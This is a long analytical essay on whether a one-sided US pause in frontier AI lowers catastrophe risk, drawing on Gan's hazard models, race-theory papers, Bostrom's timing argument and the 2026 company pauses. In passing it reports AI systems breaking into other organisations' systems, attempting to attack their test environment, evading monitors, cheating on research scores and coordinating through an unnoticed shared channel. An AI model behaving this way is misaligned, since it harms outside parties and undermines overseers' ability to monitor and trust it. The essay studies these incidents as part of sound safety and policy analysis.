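Which measure helps most depends on how much drafting there is. In the simple formula, a 10% cut in the follower's own research adds about a tenth of the lead to the catch-up time, while a 10% cut in drafting adds about a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, each cut adds about 0.6 months. With a seven-month lead and drafting at half of Chinese progress, the cut in research adds about 0.7 months and the cut in drafting about 0.3. People who think distillation's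 importance has been exaggerated therefore have more reason to concentrate on chips.

Gan's three tests hold the gap fixed and change the follower only when the pause begins. Controls that start earlier would do more because they would also widen the gap before the pause. Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies act now against both chip smuggling and distillation, they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It adds that distillation requires compute, so tighter chip controls would make copying harder. That lead is part of a favourable scenario, not a measured effect of any policy. Scott Alexander described a larger effect on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, writing that China hoped smuggled chips and stolen American advances would keep it one to two years behind instead of four to five.

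In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly distinguishes between the existing lead and the lead a government could create. In one plan, a leading company has two to nine months to spend on safety, while in another the US government secures one to three years. Gan's example reaches one year without new controls, but getting close to three would take much more than halving the rate of drafting.

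Current enforcement falls far short of this. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire reports the White House's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it took illicitly from American labs. If the claim is true, Moonshot evaded both kinds of control to train a single model. Anthropic cites a federal case in which prosecutors accused three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to extend export law to chips that Chinese companies use remotely in foreign data centres, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

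A shortage of money also limits China's compute, and would do so even if the chip controls leaked. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But a long American pause could ease the shortage if investors moved their money to Chinese labs.

Chip controls are also likely to weaken over time. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* argues that they give American companies a few years and will not stop China from eventually making its own advanced chips. A few years is long enough for any pause Gan's figures would allow. But the weakening is a problem for people who want to use the controls to widen the lead now and pause only some years later, because China might depend less on imported chips by then.

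Security also has to come early because theft of the newest American model's weights would close the gap in a day, while the catch-up formula assumes that drafting closes it gradually. China would then be level with the United States from the start of the pause, and how quickly it moved ahead would depend on its own compute. The AI Futures Project thinks that if companies secured their models, slowing capabilities in the meantime could even leave the United States with a larger lead once AI becomes superhuman.

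## Whether a one-sided pause lowers the total risk of catastrophe

An American pause could leave the United States ahead in AI without making the world safer. It lowers the chance of a catastrophe anywhere (R in the weighing rule) only if it reduces the danger from American development by more than it increases the danger from Chinese development.

Gan's preprint, the source of the catch-up formula, also contains a detailed attempt to work this out. It is a single illustrative model, and its probabilities are unmeasured assumptions. They are useful for comparing policies and finding which assumptions matter, but they are not forecasts.

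### How the model builds up risk

Gan splits the danger of AI into two parts. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability at all, and it builds up with every month the system exists. Step hazard is the danger of training a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge, meaning what researchers have learned about controlling such systems, reduces both. The hazard at any moment is

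(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard at the current level of capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, speed is the capability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge.

A hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, and the sum of the monthly hazards is the cumulative hazard H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

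During a pause, capabilities stop advancing, so step hazard stops. State hazard continues at the level set by existing systems, but it shrinks as researchers learn more about safety. What they learn also makes each later step less dangerous once development restarts. If they learned nothing, each later step would be as dangerous as before. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about competing labs, shows that delay can even increase the danger when it adds no safety knowledge at a given level of capability, because people live with the systems for longer.

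In the model, a year of safety research at the usual 5% of a country's compute cuts all later hazards to 36% of what they would otherwise be. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute that researchers get. By this rule, a leader that moved all its capability compute into safety for a year would cut later hazards to about 11%, and a leader that gave everything to customers would cut them only to about 60%. (These two figures are applications of Gan's formula.)

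### Where the numbers come from

Gan assumes that a leader going at full speed gets through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe from its own systems. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard the systems would be to control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another model of countries deciding whether to pause, puts the risk from racing at 15%.

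Gan then assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally, and that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which a full-speed leader crosses in the last three months. The follower starts six months behind. Once its systems reach the start of the takeoff period, they carry the same hazards as the leader's, but the follower learns about safety only half as fast. This last assumption strongly affects the result, and nobody has measured how fast Chinese labs learn about safety compared with American ones.

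The benefit of waiting is partly an assumption too. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict limits on each company's risk could reduce the 75% to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan sets the rate of safety learning so that a 12-month pause with ordinary safety spending reduces the leader's own risk by the same amount. The model can show how much of this benefit remains when another country keeps racing, and how the benefit changes with the type of rule, but it can't be evidence that a year of safety research would help, because it assumes so from the start.

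### What different American policies would do

The table gives the chance of a catastrophe during the takeoff period when the follower races throughout. The "total" column assumes that the danger ends in both countries as soon as either completes takeoff. The next two columns split that total by where the catastrophe starts. The last column instead counts the danger until both countries have completed takeoff.

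| Leader's policy | Total | Starts with leader | Starts with follower | Total if both must finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Cap of 5% of compute on capabilities, with 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 25% of compute on safety, with no slowdown | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
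| Lag on the models used for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

Under the main assumption, a pause with safety research cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. Pausing without the research cuts it only to 71%, and doing more research without pausing cuts it to 57%. The comparison is imperfect because the paused leader spends more than half of its compute on safety, while the unpaused one spends a quarter. But it suggests that anyone designing a pause should care at least as much about how the freed compute is used as about the pause itself. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, which sends all compute to customers, corresponds to the 71% case.

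The 12-month pause that brings total risk to 29% also erases the leader's lead, so the two countries are level when the leader restarts. The cap on capability research leaves a higher total risk, 41%, but keeps the leader at least 4.5 months ahead.

A 12-month pause also delays the end of takeoff by less than 12 months. Compute keeps accumulating during the pause, so by Gan's formulas the leader then gets through takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18. The model assumes that a given gain in capability carries the same step hazard whether it takes a month or a year. People who oppose pauses because they expect a dangerous jump afterwards would say this assumption makes the pause look too good.

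Chip controls and better security would lower the risk further. If the follower's drafting closed the gap at half the usual rate, the same 12-month pause would leave a 25% risk, and the leader could extend the pause to about 15 months, cutting the risk to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would help less. The risk would then be 28% with the 12-month pause and 24% with the longest pause that kept the leader ahead.

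A mutual pause of 12 months leaves a 27% risk, only two percentage points lower than the one-sided pause. This is good news for people with the house-fire view, because one country stopping for a year gets most of the benefit of both stopping. China's participation makes a longer pause possible, since a leader that stopped alone for two or three years would be overtaken. A mutual pause lowers the risk to about 7% if it lasts two years and 2.3% if it lasts three.

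### Why a risk ceiling and a research lag backfire

In Gan's model, a monthly risk ceiling and a lag on research models are both worse than racing, although they sound more moderate than a pause. Under the ceiling, the leader slows down only enough to stay within the limit and moves the compute it saves into safety research. The lag restricts the leader's researchers to older AI models.

Without a foreign rival, the ceiling would lower the leader's own catastrophe probability from 75% to 65%, and the lag would lower it to 68%. But both rules slow the leader mostly towards the end of the takeoff period. The ceiling has little effect until systems become dangerous, and the lag has the most effect once each new model is much better at research than the last.

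Slowing down when the leader's systems are already very capable is a bad idea if a follower is close behind, because the follower has a lot to copy and can catch up at a high level of capability. Two countries then have extremely dangerous systems at once, and for longer. On Gan's inputs, the hazard of simply having a frontier system is about 250 times as high at the end of a full-speed takeoff as at the start. The follower also knows less about safety. After two years at half the leader's ordinary rate of learning, its systems would be about 2.8 times as hazardous as the leader's at the same capability and speed. The chance that a catastrophe starts with the follower rises from 13% in the race to 36% under the lag and 47% under the ceiling.

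A pause at the start of takeoff avoids most of this. Existing systems are still fairly weak then, with a state hazard of about 0.2% a month on Gan's inputs, so waiting adds little risk. The follower can catch up, but only to a level where its systems are not yet very dangerous either.

An American regulator who watched only American companies could easily miss the problem, because both rules lower the risk from those companies. The regulator could make the same mistake with a limit on research compute. In Gan's model, American labs with no foreign rival would do best to spend only 0.06% of their compute on capabilities, which would leave a 6% chance of catastrophe. If they spent that little while a follower raced, they would lose the lead after about 13.6 months. The best constant share that keeps them ahead is 2.5%, but the risk is then 57%, and more than half of it comes from the follower.

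The AI Futures Project disagrees with Gan about when to slow down. It thinks extra time is more useful late in takeoff, when researchers will have smarter AI systems to help them with safety. It therefore objects to fixed caps on compute, which add most of their time early. Gan's calibration leaves out this advantage of waiting, because a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge at every level of capability. If later research added much more, the ceiling and the lag would do better than they do in the table.

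The project would also relax its limit if China sped up, whereas Gan's ceiling is fixed. But the project concedes that spending more time at low capability might be better if rivals can easily steal or distil American models. Rivals can do this in Gan's race, and the present situation is similar.

### If the first arrival does not end the danger

The encouraging results depend on the strong assumption that the follower's danger ends when the leader finishes. Gan describes this as an assumption, not a result of the model, and gives a defensive intervention as an example of how it might happen. The leader would need to have kept control of its own system and then use it to stop the follower's programme or make it safe. The follower's government would have to accept this or be unable to prevent it. The assumption must also hold if China finishes first, in which case the Chinese system would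 have to make American ones safe.

If the follower's takeoff runs to completion instead, the chance of catastrophe is 99% with a race and 94% with a pause. The pause still removes roughly a third to a half of the cumulative hazard, but so much remains that the probability falls only slightly. Most of the remaining hazard comes from the follower, which still has to get through the most dangerous part of takeoff while learning about safety at half speed.

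The pause looks much better if the follower learns faster. If both countries learn equally quickly, the estimated risk of catastrophe is 94% with a race and 62% with a pause. If the follower keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the estimated risk with a pause is 47%. So if American success would not protect the world from Chinese systems, an American pause would do far more good if Chinese labs could use what American safety researchers learned during it. This is a reason to publish safety work even though some of it may help rivals build more capable systems. It also complicates the case for tighter security, because rules that stop Chinese labs from copying capabilities could also stop them from learning about safety.

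The ranking of policies also changes when both countries must finish. The total risk is then 86% under the 5% cap and 94% under the pause. The best policy in Gan's comparison is a tighter cap of 0.85% on capabilities, with 25% on safety. Under that policy, the leader takes almost four years to finish, and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes. The total risk is 67%, all but a few points of it from the follower. A slow leader lowers the risk, even when it can't remove it, because the follower has less to copy and more time to learn about safety.

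### A slower takeoff or a smaller danger

Gan also tests a takeoff that lasts 36 months at full speed, which is slow but not extreme. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for the same stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecaster.

With a 36-month takeoff, the total risk of catastrophe in the race is 87%. The leader's own risk at full speed is still 75% by assumption, but a follower six months behind is closer relative to the length of the takeoff, which probably explains why the total is higher than in the main case. The best one-sided pause begins at month 14.8, lasts about 12 months and leaves a 49% risk. That is a reduction of 38 percentage points, compared with 51 in the main case.

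Many people think 75% is far too high a starting risk. Gan's lower case starts from 25% for a full-speed leader without a rival, which rises to 28% in a race between two countries. Gan does not report the one-sided pause for this case, but scaling down the pause's cumulative hazard in the same proportion gives about 7%. The pause would still remove most of the danger, but the gain would be only about 21 points. When both countries must finish, the same scaling gives roughly 60% for the race and 44% for the pause, a larger drop than the main case's, from 99% to 94%. A very high starting risk can therefore make a pause look almost useless when the follower's danger continues, because the remaining hazard still makes catastrophe very likely.

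A pause with safety research lowers the total risk in all of these tests, though the reduction ranges from 5 to 51 points. The risk always falls partly because neither country in the model reacts to a narrower lead. After the pause, the leader goes back to using 5% of its compute for safety, even if the follower has caught up, and the follower carries on as before. Other models of AI races are mainly about how such choices change as the lead narrows.

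### What a narrower lead does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known of these models. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Taking precautions slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

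Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also what winning would be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It has no reason to cut corners as long as (1 − e)s is at least as large as s − Δ, so the safest the leader can afford to be is

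s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at its highest, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. Halving the enmity would bring it back down to 60%.

The two models disagree about a pause that uses up the whole lead. In Gan's model, that pause gives the lowest risk of any policy in the table, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that restarts with no lead takes no precautions at all. They disagree because each leaves out an effect that the other includes. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include time for researchers to learn, so a pause could only do harm. In Gan's model, the leader never cuts its safety research to stay ahead, so a narrow lead doesn't add risk in that way. A real pause would probably have both effects, and which is larger depends on how much researchers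 learn and on whether anything stops American companies from cutting corners when they restart.

Armstrong and colleagues give some support to the house-fire view, because in their model extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. If nobody knows any team's capabilities, including their own, capability and safety matter equally, and each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A country that left the race for good would therefore make the others a little more careful, but one that everyone expected back in a year might not.

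*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. The country with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to, and the size of its advantage depends on a quantity called decisiveness. If one country's score is higher by 0.1, the formula gives it about a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 10, and over 99% when it is 50. When decisiveness is high, evenly matched rivals can greatly improve their chances by skimping on safety, and the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues. When it is low, skimping helps them little, so both stay fairly careful even if the lead disappears.

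The damage from a narrower lead therefore depends on how predictable AI progress is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the finish nears and researchers learn what they need to do. Their example is the atomic bomb. Until about 1940, scientists in rival countries openly published important results on nuclear fission. By 1945, the United States was confident enough of success to carry out the first test, even though Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows this pattern, it would be more dangerous for the United States to resume with no lead over China late in takeoff than early on.

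They also find that countries take more risks when they believe they are behind, whether or not they are. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force believed them. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. A paused United States could make a similar mistake. Chinese labs may keep their best models private, so American officials would have to guess how much of the US lead was left. If they guessed too low, they might rush to restart development unnecessarily.

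In an extension of their model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, much as in Gan's case where both countries must finish. Both countries then take less care, because each benefits less from its own precautions. The total risk rises for that reason and because the likely loser tends to be less careful. So if an American success would not end the danger from China, American developers would also have less incentive to be careful.

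However, a wide lead is not always safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if the rivalry is moderate, or the country behind is weak, that country avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up. A pause would let it catch up and so remove its reason for holding back. In a bitter rivalry, the country behind may gamble on an unsafe system before it catches up, and letting it draw closer might make it less willing to gamble.

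A little evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and people also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A simple game can't show how governments would act, but the result fits the worry that a pause could shift the temptation to develop unsafely from one country to the other. Chinese developers might feel less pressure as they caught up, while American developers would feel more after losing their lead.

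How much this matters depends partly on the law. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that would all be hit by a disaster. In the model, firms that face a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop too, so fear of disaster alone would not keep an American company cautious once the pause ended. Congress could require companies to keep spending a fixed share of their compute on safety after the restart, and could end the pause while some of the American lead remained. These measures would reduce the corner-cutting that Armstrong and colleagues predict among American companies, but they would not bind labs in China.

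## What the extra time would be worth, and when to take it

A pause makes later systems safer only if somebody learns something during it. In Gan's model, a pause with safety research does far better than one without, but the model assumes that researchers keep learning while capabilities stand still. Critics of pausing have doubted that assumption since 2023.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

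Nora Belrose argued in that year's debate that a pause would stall safety research because the research depends on feedback. Researchers watch a system misbehave, choose a correction and check whether it worked. During a pause, they could test ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already control pretty well. She expected plausible but false theories to become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

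Her evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she called the last "pause". Researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they theorised, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. She thinks little of that work has lasted. She also noted that the most useful safety methods, such as training on human feedback, had made models more capable. A regulator would find it hard to allow progress on safety while forbidding progress on capabilities.

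The comparison with the years before 2020 seems weak­, because a pause would not take existing models away.

 

Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that researchers could already learn a huge amount by studying the models of the time. A pause now would leave them with systems that can do some of the research, rather than with GPT-4, which they would have had if the pause had come in 2023.

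Much work on existing models also remains undone. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, who believes that only about 20 of more than 1,000 people at OpenAI work on keeping self-improving AI under control. Shavit lists projects that any good researcher at a top lab could start, such as finding out when AI systems collude, or removing every opportunity to cheat from old training environments and testing whether a model trained on what remains stops cheating. Drake Thomas of Anthropic would use slower development to improve interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), investigate individual incidents in depth and give outside auditors more practice.

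None of this seems to need a stronger model, but it doesn't strictly need a pause either. OpenAI could move researchers to these projects tomorrow. A pause would help mainly by freeing people who now work on capabilities, and only if their employers gave them safety work to do.

Newer evidence also supports Belrose's side. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. Without the stronger model, researchers might not have known what to test for.

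Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release audits had not warned it of the severe misalignment behind its security incidents. It has since added tests for this, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. The failure was in models Anthropic had already built, so its researchers still had important things to learn from them. The fact that some dangers will appear only in the next generation is a poor reason to build it before finding the dangers in current models.

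### An experiment with automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how much safety research an existing model can do. Each team of five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, had one fault to reduce in a small open model. The ten faults included deception, hallucination and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Each researcher proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade copying answers from Opus or any other stronger model.

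The best methods reduced all ten faults. The gains also appeared on a test the automated researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The automated teams beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the automated teams, because the humans had one attempt and no feedback, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150. But each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human, so a company could run many of them during a pause.

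Another experiment bears more directly on whether today's models can help make their successors safe. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. The result is encouraging, although Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that was used to measure its success.

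All ten faults in the experiment already had tests. Chen and colleagues warn that automated researchers have nothing to work towards when a fault is new or very rare, and that faults which emerge only over days of independent work would take much longer to study. The automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. The experiment is therefore an answer to Belrose only for known problems, though these are plentiful.

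How much of this work could continue would depend on the wording of the pause. A limit on automated research would need an exception for safety research. A ban on fine-tuning large models would allow the experiments on small models but probably not the one on Opus.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with their own pauses

Both companies stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

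| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release; research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models; briefly, its own tests; higher-risk reinforcement learning |
| For how long | Two weeks for the training; until 28 August for the largest planned run | Several weeks for the higher-risk training, with some still paused at the end of August |
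| What changed | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, stricter evidence of safe behaviour | A new monitoring system, new rules for outside testers, more security staff |

Neither company stopped everything. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest runs were on hold. The first emergency measures probably also interrupted safety research, since they covered any frontier model that could run code in the research clusters. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers then decided case by case what could resume, and moved safety work to the new secure systems first.

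Much of the time went on security engineering. OpenAI had monitored only the training and internal uses it considered most dangerous. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors now check each piece of text as the model produces it and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so restarting with these safeguards would make the work safer but somewhat slower.

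OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the July break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while the newer Astra never did. The pause can't account for all of the improvement, because OpenAI attributes it to several long-running projects. The test also measures a failure that OpenAI already knew about.

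Anthropic made similar repairs. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company modified its new monitor so that training would not reward models for evading it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the paused training had resumed by 1 September.

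There is little sign that rivals waited. OpenAI mentioned no promise from another company to stop, and Anthropic stopped because of its own incidents. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had weakened a promise to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) links that change to concern about one developer pausing alone for safety.

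These pauses show that a few weeks can be useful when a company knows what it has to fix. Two weeks is only about 7% of a seven-month national lead. The pauses are much weaker evidence for the value of a year, part of which would have to be spent on problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

### Saving the lead for later

If extra time is valuable, the United States still has to decide when to take it. A pause uses up a country's lead over its rivals, so a country that pauses early may have no lead left when AI systems become dangerous.

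Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argued in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the closer the international race is when AI reaches human level and beyond, the less slack anyone has for safety. He wrote that an American slowdown without a strong agreement would narrow the country's lead and leave it less able to pause "when it counts". Shulman supports international agreements and wants governments to be able to restrain their own companies, but he objects to one country stopping early and alone.

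Another participant replied that a pause would also slow a country that copies the leader. Shulman accepted that this was partly true, but he expected the gap to close anyway. He also thought most of the slowing would come early, when it matters less.

Whether a country can spend its lead only once depends on how the follower makes progress. In Gan's simple formula, the gap moves back towards its old size when the leader returns to full speed, because a follower that is close behind has less to copy. Suppose the lead is seven months and drafting provides half of China's progress. A three-month American halt would then shrink the capability gap by 39%. After another year at full speed, the gap would be back to 84% of its original size. If China did no drafting, the gap would not recover at all. (These figures apply Gan's formula and do not appear in the preprint.)

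An early pause therefore damages the lead most when the dangerous stage is close but has not yet arrived. If that stage is several years away, much of the lead could return before then. But the formula assumes steady progress, and a sudden acceleration in AI research would leave no time for the lead to recover.

### Bostrom's case for pausing late

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that the best time to pause is near the end. He asks when to launch superintelligence if the aim is to give people alive today the longest and best lives. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it cures ageing. Launching at once gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if

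(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that everyone dies. The condition holds for any x below about 97%.

Waiting can still be better than launching at once. People die during the delay, but safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (2.5%) and m₁ (0.07%). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.

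With a 20% starting risk, the best delay is about eight months if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, 2.6 years if it cuts it by half, and 1.3 years if it cuts it by 90%. The delay is longest at the middle rate because slow research makes waiting hardly worthwhile, while very fast research removes most of the risk early.

Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress change over time. He expects a "safety windfall" once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can study that system and use it to help with their work. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then wait for months or a few years before launching it fully.

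Bostrom considers it a relatively attractive kind of pause when the leading developer uses its lead to take precautions, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leading developers are only months apart, so such a pause would have to be short. A national pause could last somewhat longer, since the gap between the United States and China is larger than the gaps between American companies. But it would also bring the risks that Bostrom associates with government moratoriums, including exemptions for the military and rules that outlast their purpose.

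Critics object to what Bostrom is trying to maximise. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter pointed out that Bostrom treats the chance of catastrophe as equivalent to the expected share of humanity killed, so the simple model would also favour a launch that killed most people and gave the rest very long lives. Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, and that his later models add other considerations. In a note on the paper's forum version, he says he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but set it aside.

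So the paper does not show that hurrying towards superintelligence would make a catastrophe less likely. The argument for a late pause does not depend on Bostrom's choice of goal, because anyone would want to take extra time when it teaches researchers the most. But the windfall is an assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. OpenAI learned from having a stronger model in July, but Anthropic says that as models advance, it becomes harder to monitor them and to stop them from cheating in training.

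Hurrying to build a much stronger system and then pausing to study it safely may also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked other companies during an evaluation, and a pause before release would not have prevented that. A leader taking this approach would have to be confident that it could contain the system from the first day.

### Reasons not to wait

A country that keeps its lead so that it can pause later has to recognise when to pause. Events in 2026 suggest that this would be difficult. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's models had access for months during training to what amounted to a shared message board, and the company noticed only after the break-in. If a leading developer can miss this in its own systems, a government could easily miss the last safe moment to pause.

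That moment may also be close. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, believes several American companies are about to automate all of AI research. He expects that improvements that now take three to six months would then arrive at least every 24 hours. This is a bold forecast, and experiments that need a lot of compute could slow progress considerably. But if he is even partly right, a government that needs weeks to order a pause would have to start before the acceleration was obvious.

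Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, concludes that stopping alone is already rational. He adds that this depends on how dangerous the situation is and would not be true in every race. Mowshowitz did not agree in August, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

Institutions also need practice. A government that has never ordered a pause doesn't know whether its inspectors can tell safety research from capability research, or how long companies need to restart. It could find out with a short early pause. On the same assumptions as before, a one-month halt would shrink the gap by about 14%, and a year later the gap would be about 6% smaller than without the halt. That loss is modest compared with the value of learning whether the system works.

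Bostrom warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. A supporter of pausing answered that this might have been true in 2023 but seems unlikely in 2026. The summer's incidents make a pause easier to explain, but a test with a fixed end date would probably still damage public trust less than an open-ended pause with no visible results.

### Overhang and the fast restart

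During even a well-timed pause, chips and ideas may pile up and allow unusually fast progress once it ends, a problem called overhang. In 2023 Belrose calculated that if the price-performance of AI chips kept doubling every 2.5 years, a ten-year pause would end with chips that offer 16 times the performance per dollar.

By the same trend, hardware would improve by only about 32% in a one-year pause. The number of chips matters more over such a short period. In Gan's scenario, American compute doubles every six months, so companies would have four times as much after a year and could do research about twice as fast. A freeze on data centres would prevent most of this build-up, but a rule requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers would not, because they could move the chips back to research the day the rule ended.

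Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a related warning in the same year about a partial pause that banned large training runs but left companies free to improve algorithms, hardware and finished models. Such a pause might end because somebody found a way round the ban, or because people felt that its supporters had raised a false alarm. Progress could then be far faster than if there had been no pause, and the international race more intense.

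He still thought an American law against training runs larger than those of the time would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without progress on international enforcement or any limit on hardware. He had very low confidence in this judgement, but he hoped such a law would show other countries how serious the threat was. He guessed that a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

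Overhang works differently if rivals never stopped. After a worldwide pause, every developer would jump from the same old level into unknown territory. If only American companies paused, Chinese labs would have kept using their chips and advancing, so the American companies would first pass through levels that Chinese systems had already reached, where some of the dangers might be known. The jump would become more dangerous once the American companies passed the Chinese frontier with several times as much compute.

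A one-sided American pause cannot stop progress in hardware or algorithms in China. A common reply to the overhang argument, that a proper pause would stop both, may therefore be a good answer for a treaty but not for a pause by the United States alone.

The pressure to restart all at once, which Belrose predicted in 2023, would also be stronger if a rival were close behind or already ahead. American regulators could reduce the danger by releasing research compute in stages and checking each new model before allowing the next. But that takes time too, so the United States would have to end the pause well before China caught up.

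## What it would cost to be second

The United States would need to end a pause before China caught up only if it would be very bad for China to take the lead. People with the arms-race view usually treat this as obvious, combining three claims that could each be true without the others: that the leading country would gain military or cyber superiority, that a Chinese lead would entrench authoritarian rule, and that the lead would become permanent. Together these claims largely determine v in the weighing rule, which is the harm of a rival getting ahead as a share of the harm of a catastrophe.

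### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

*2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, is the fullest statement of these claims by an AI developer. It describes two versions of the year 2028. Anthropic expects that by then AI will be capable of transforming the economy and the balance of power.

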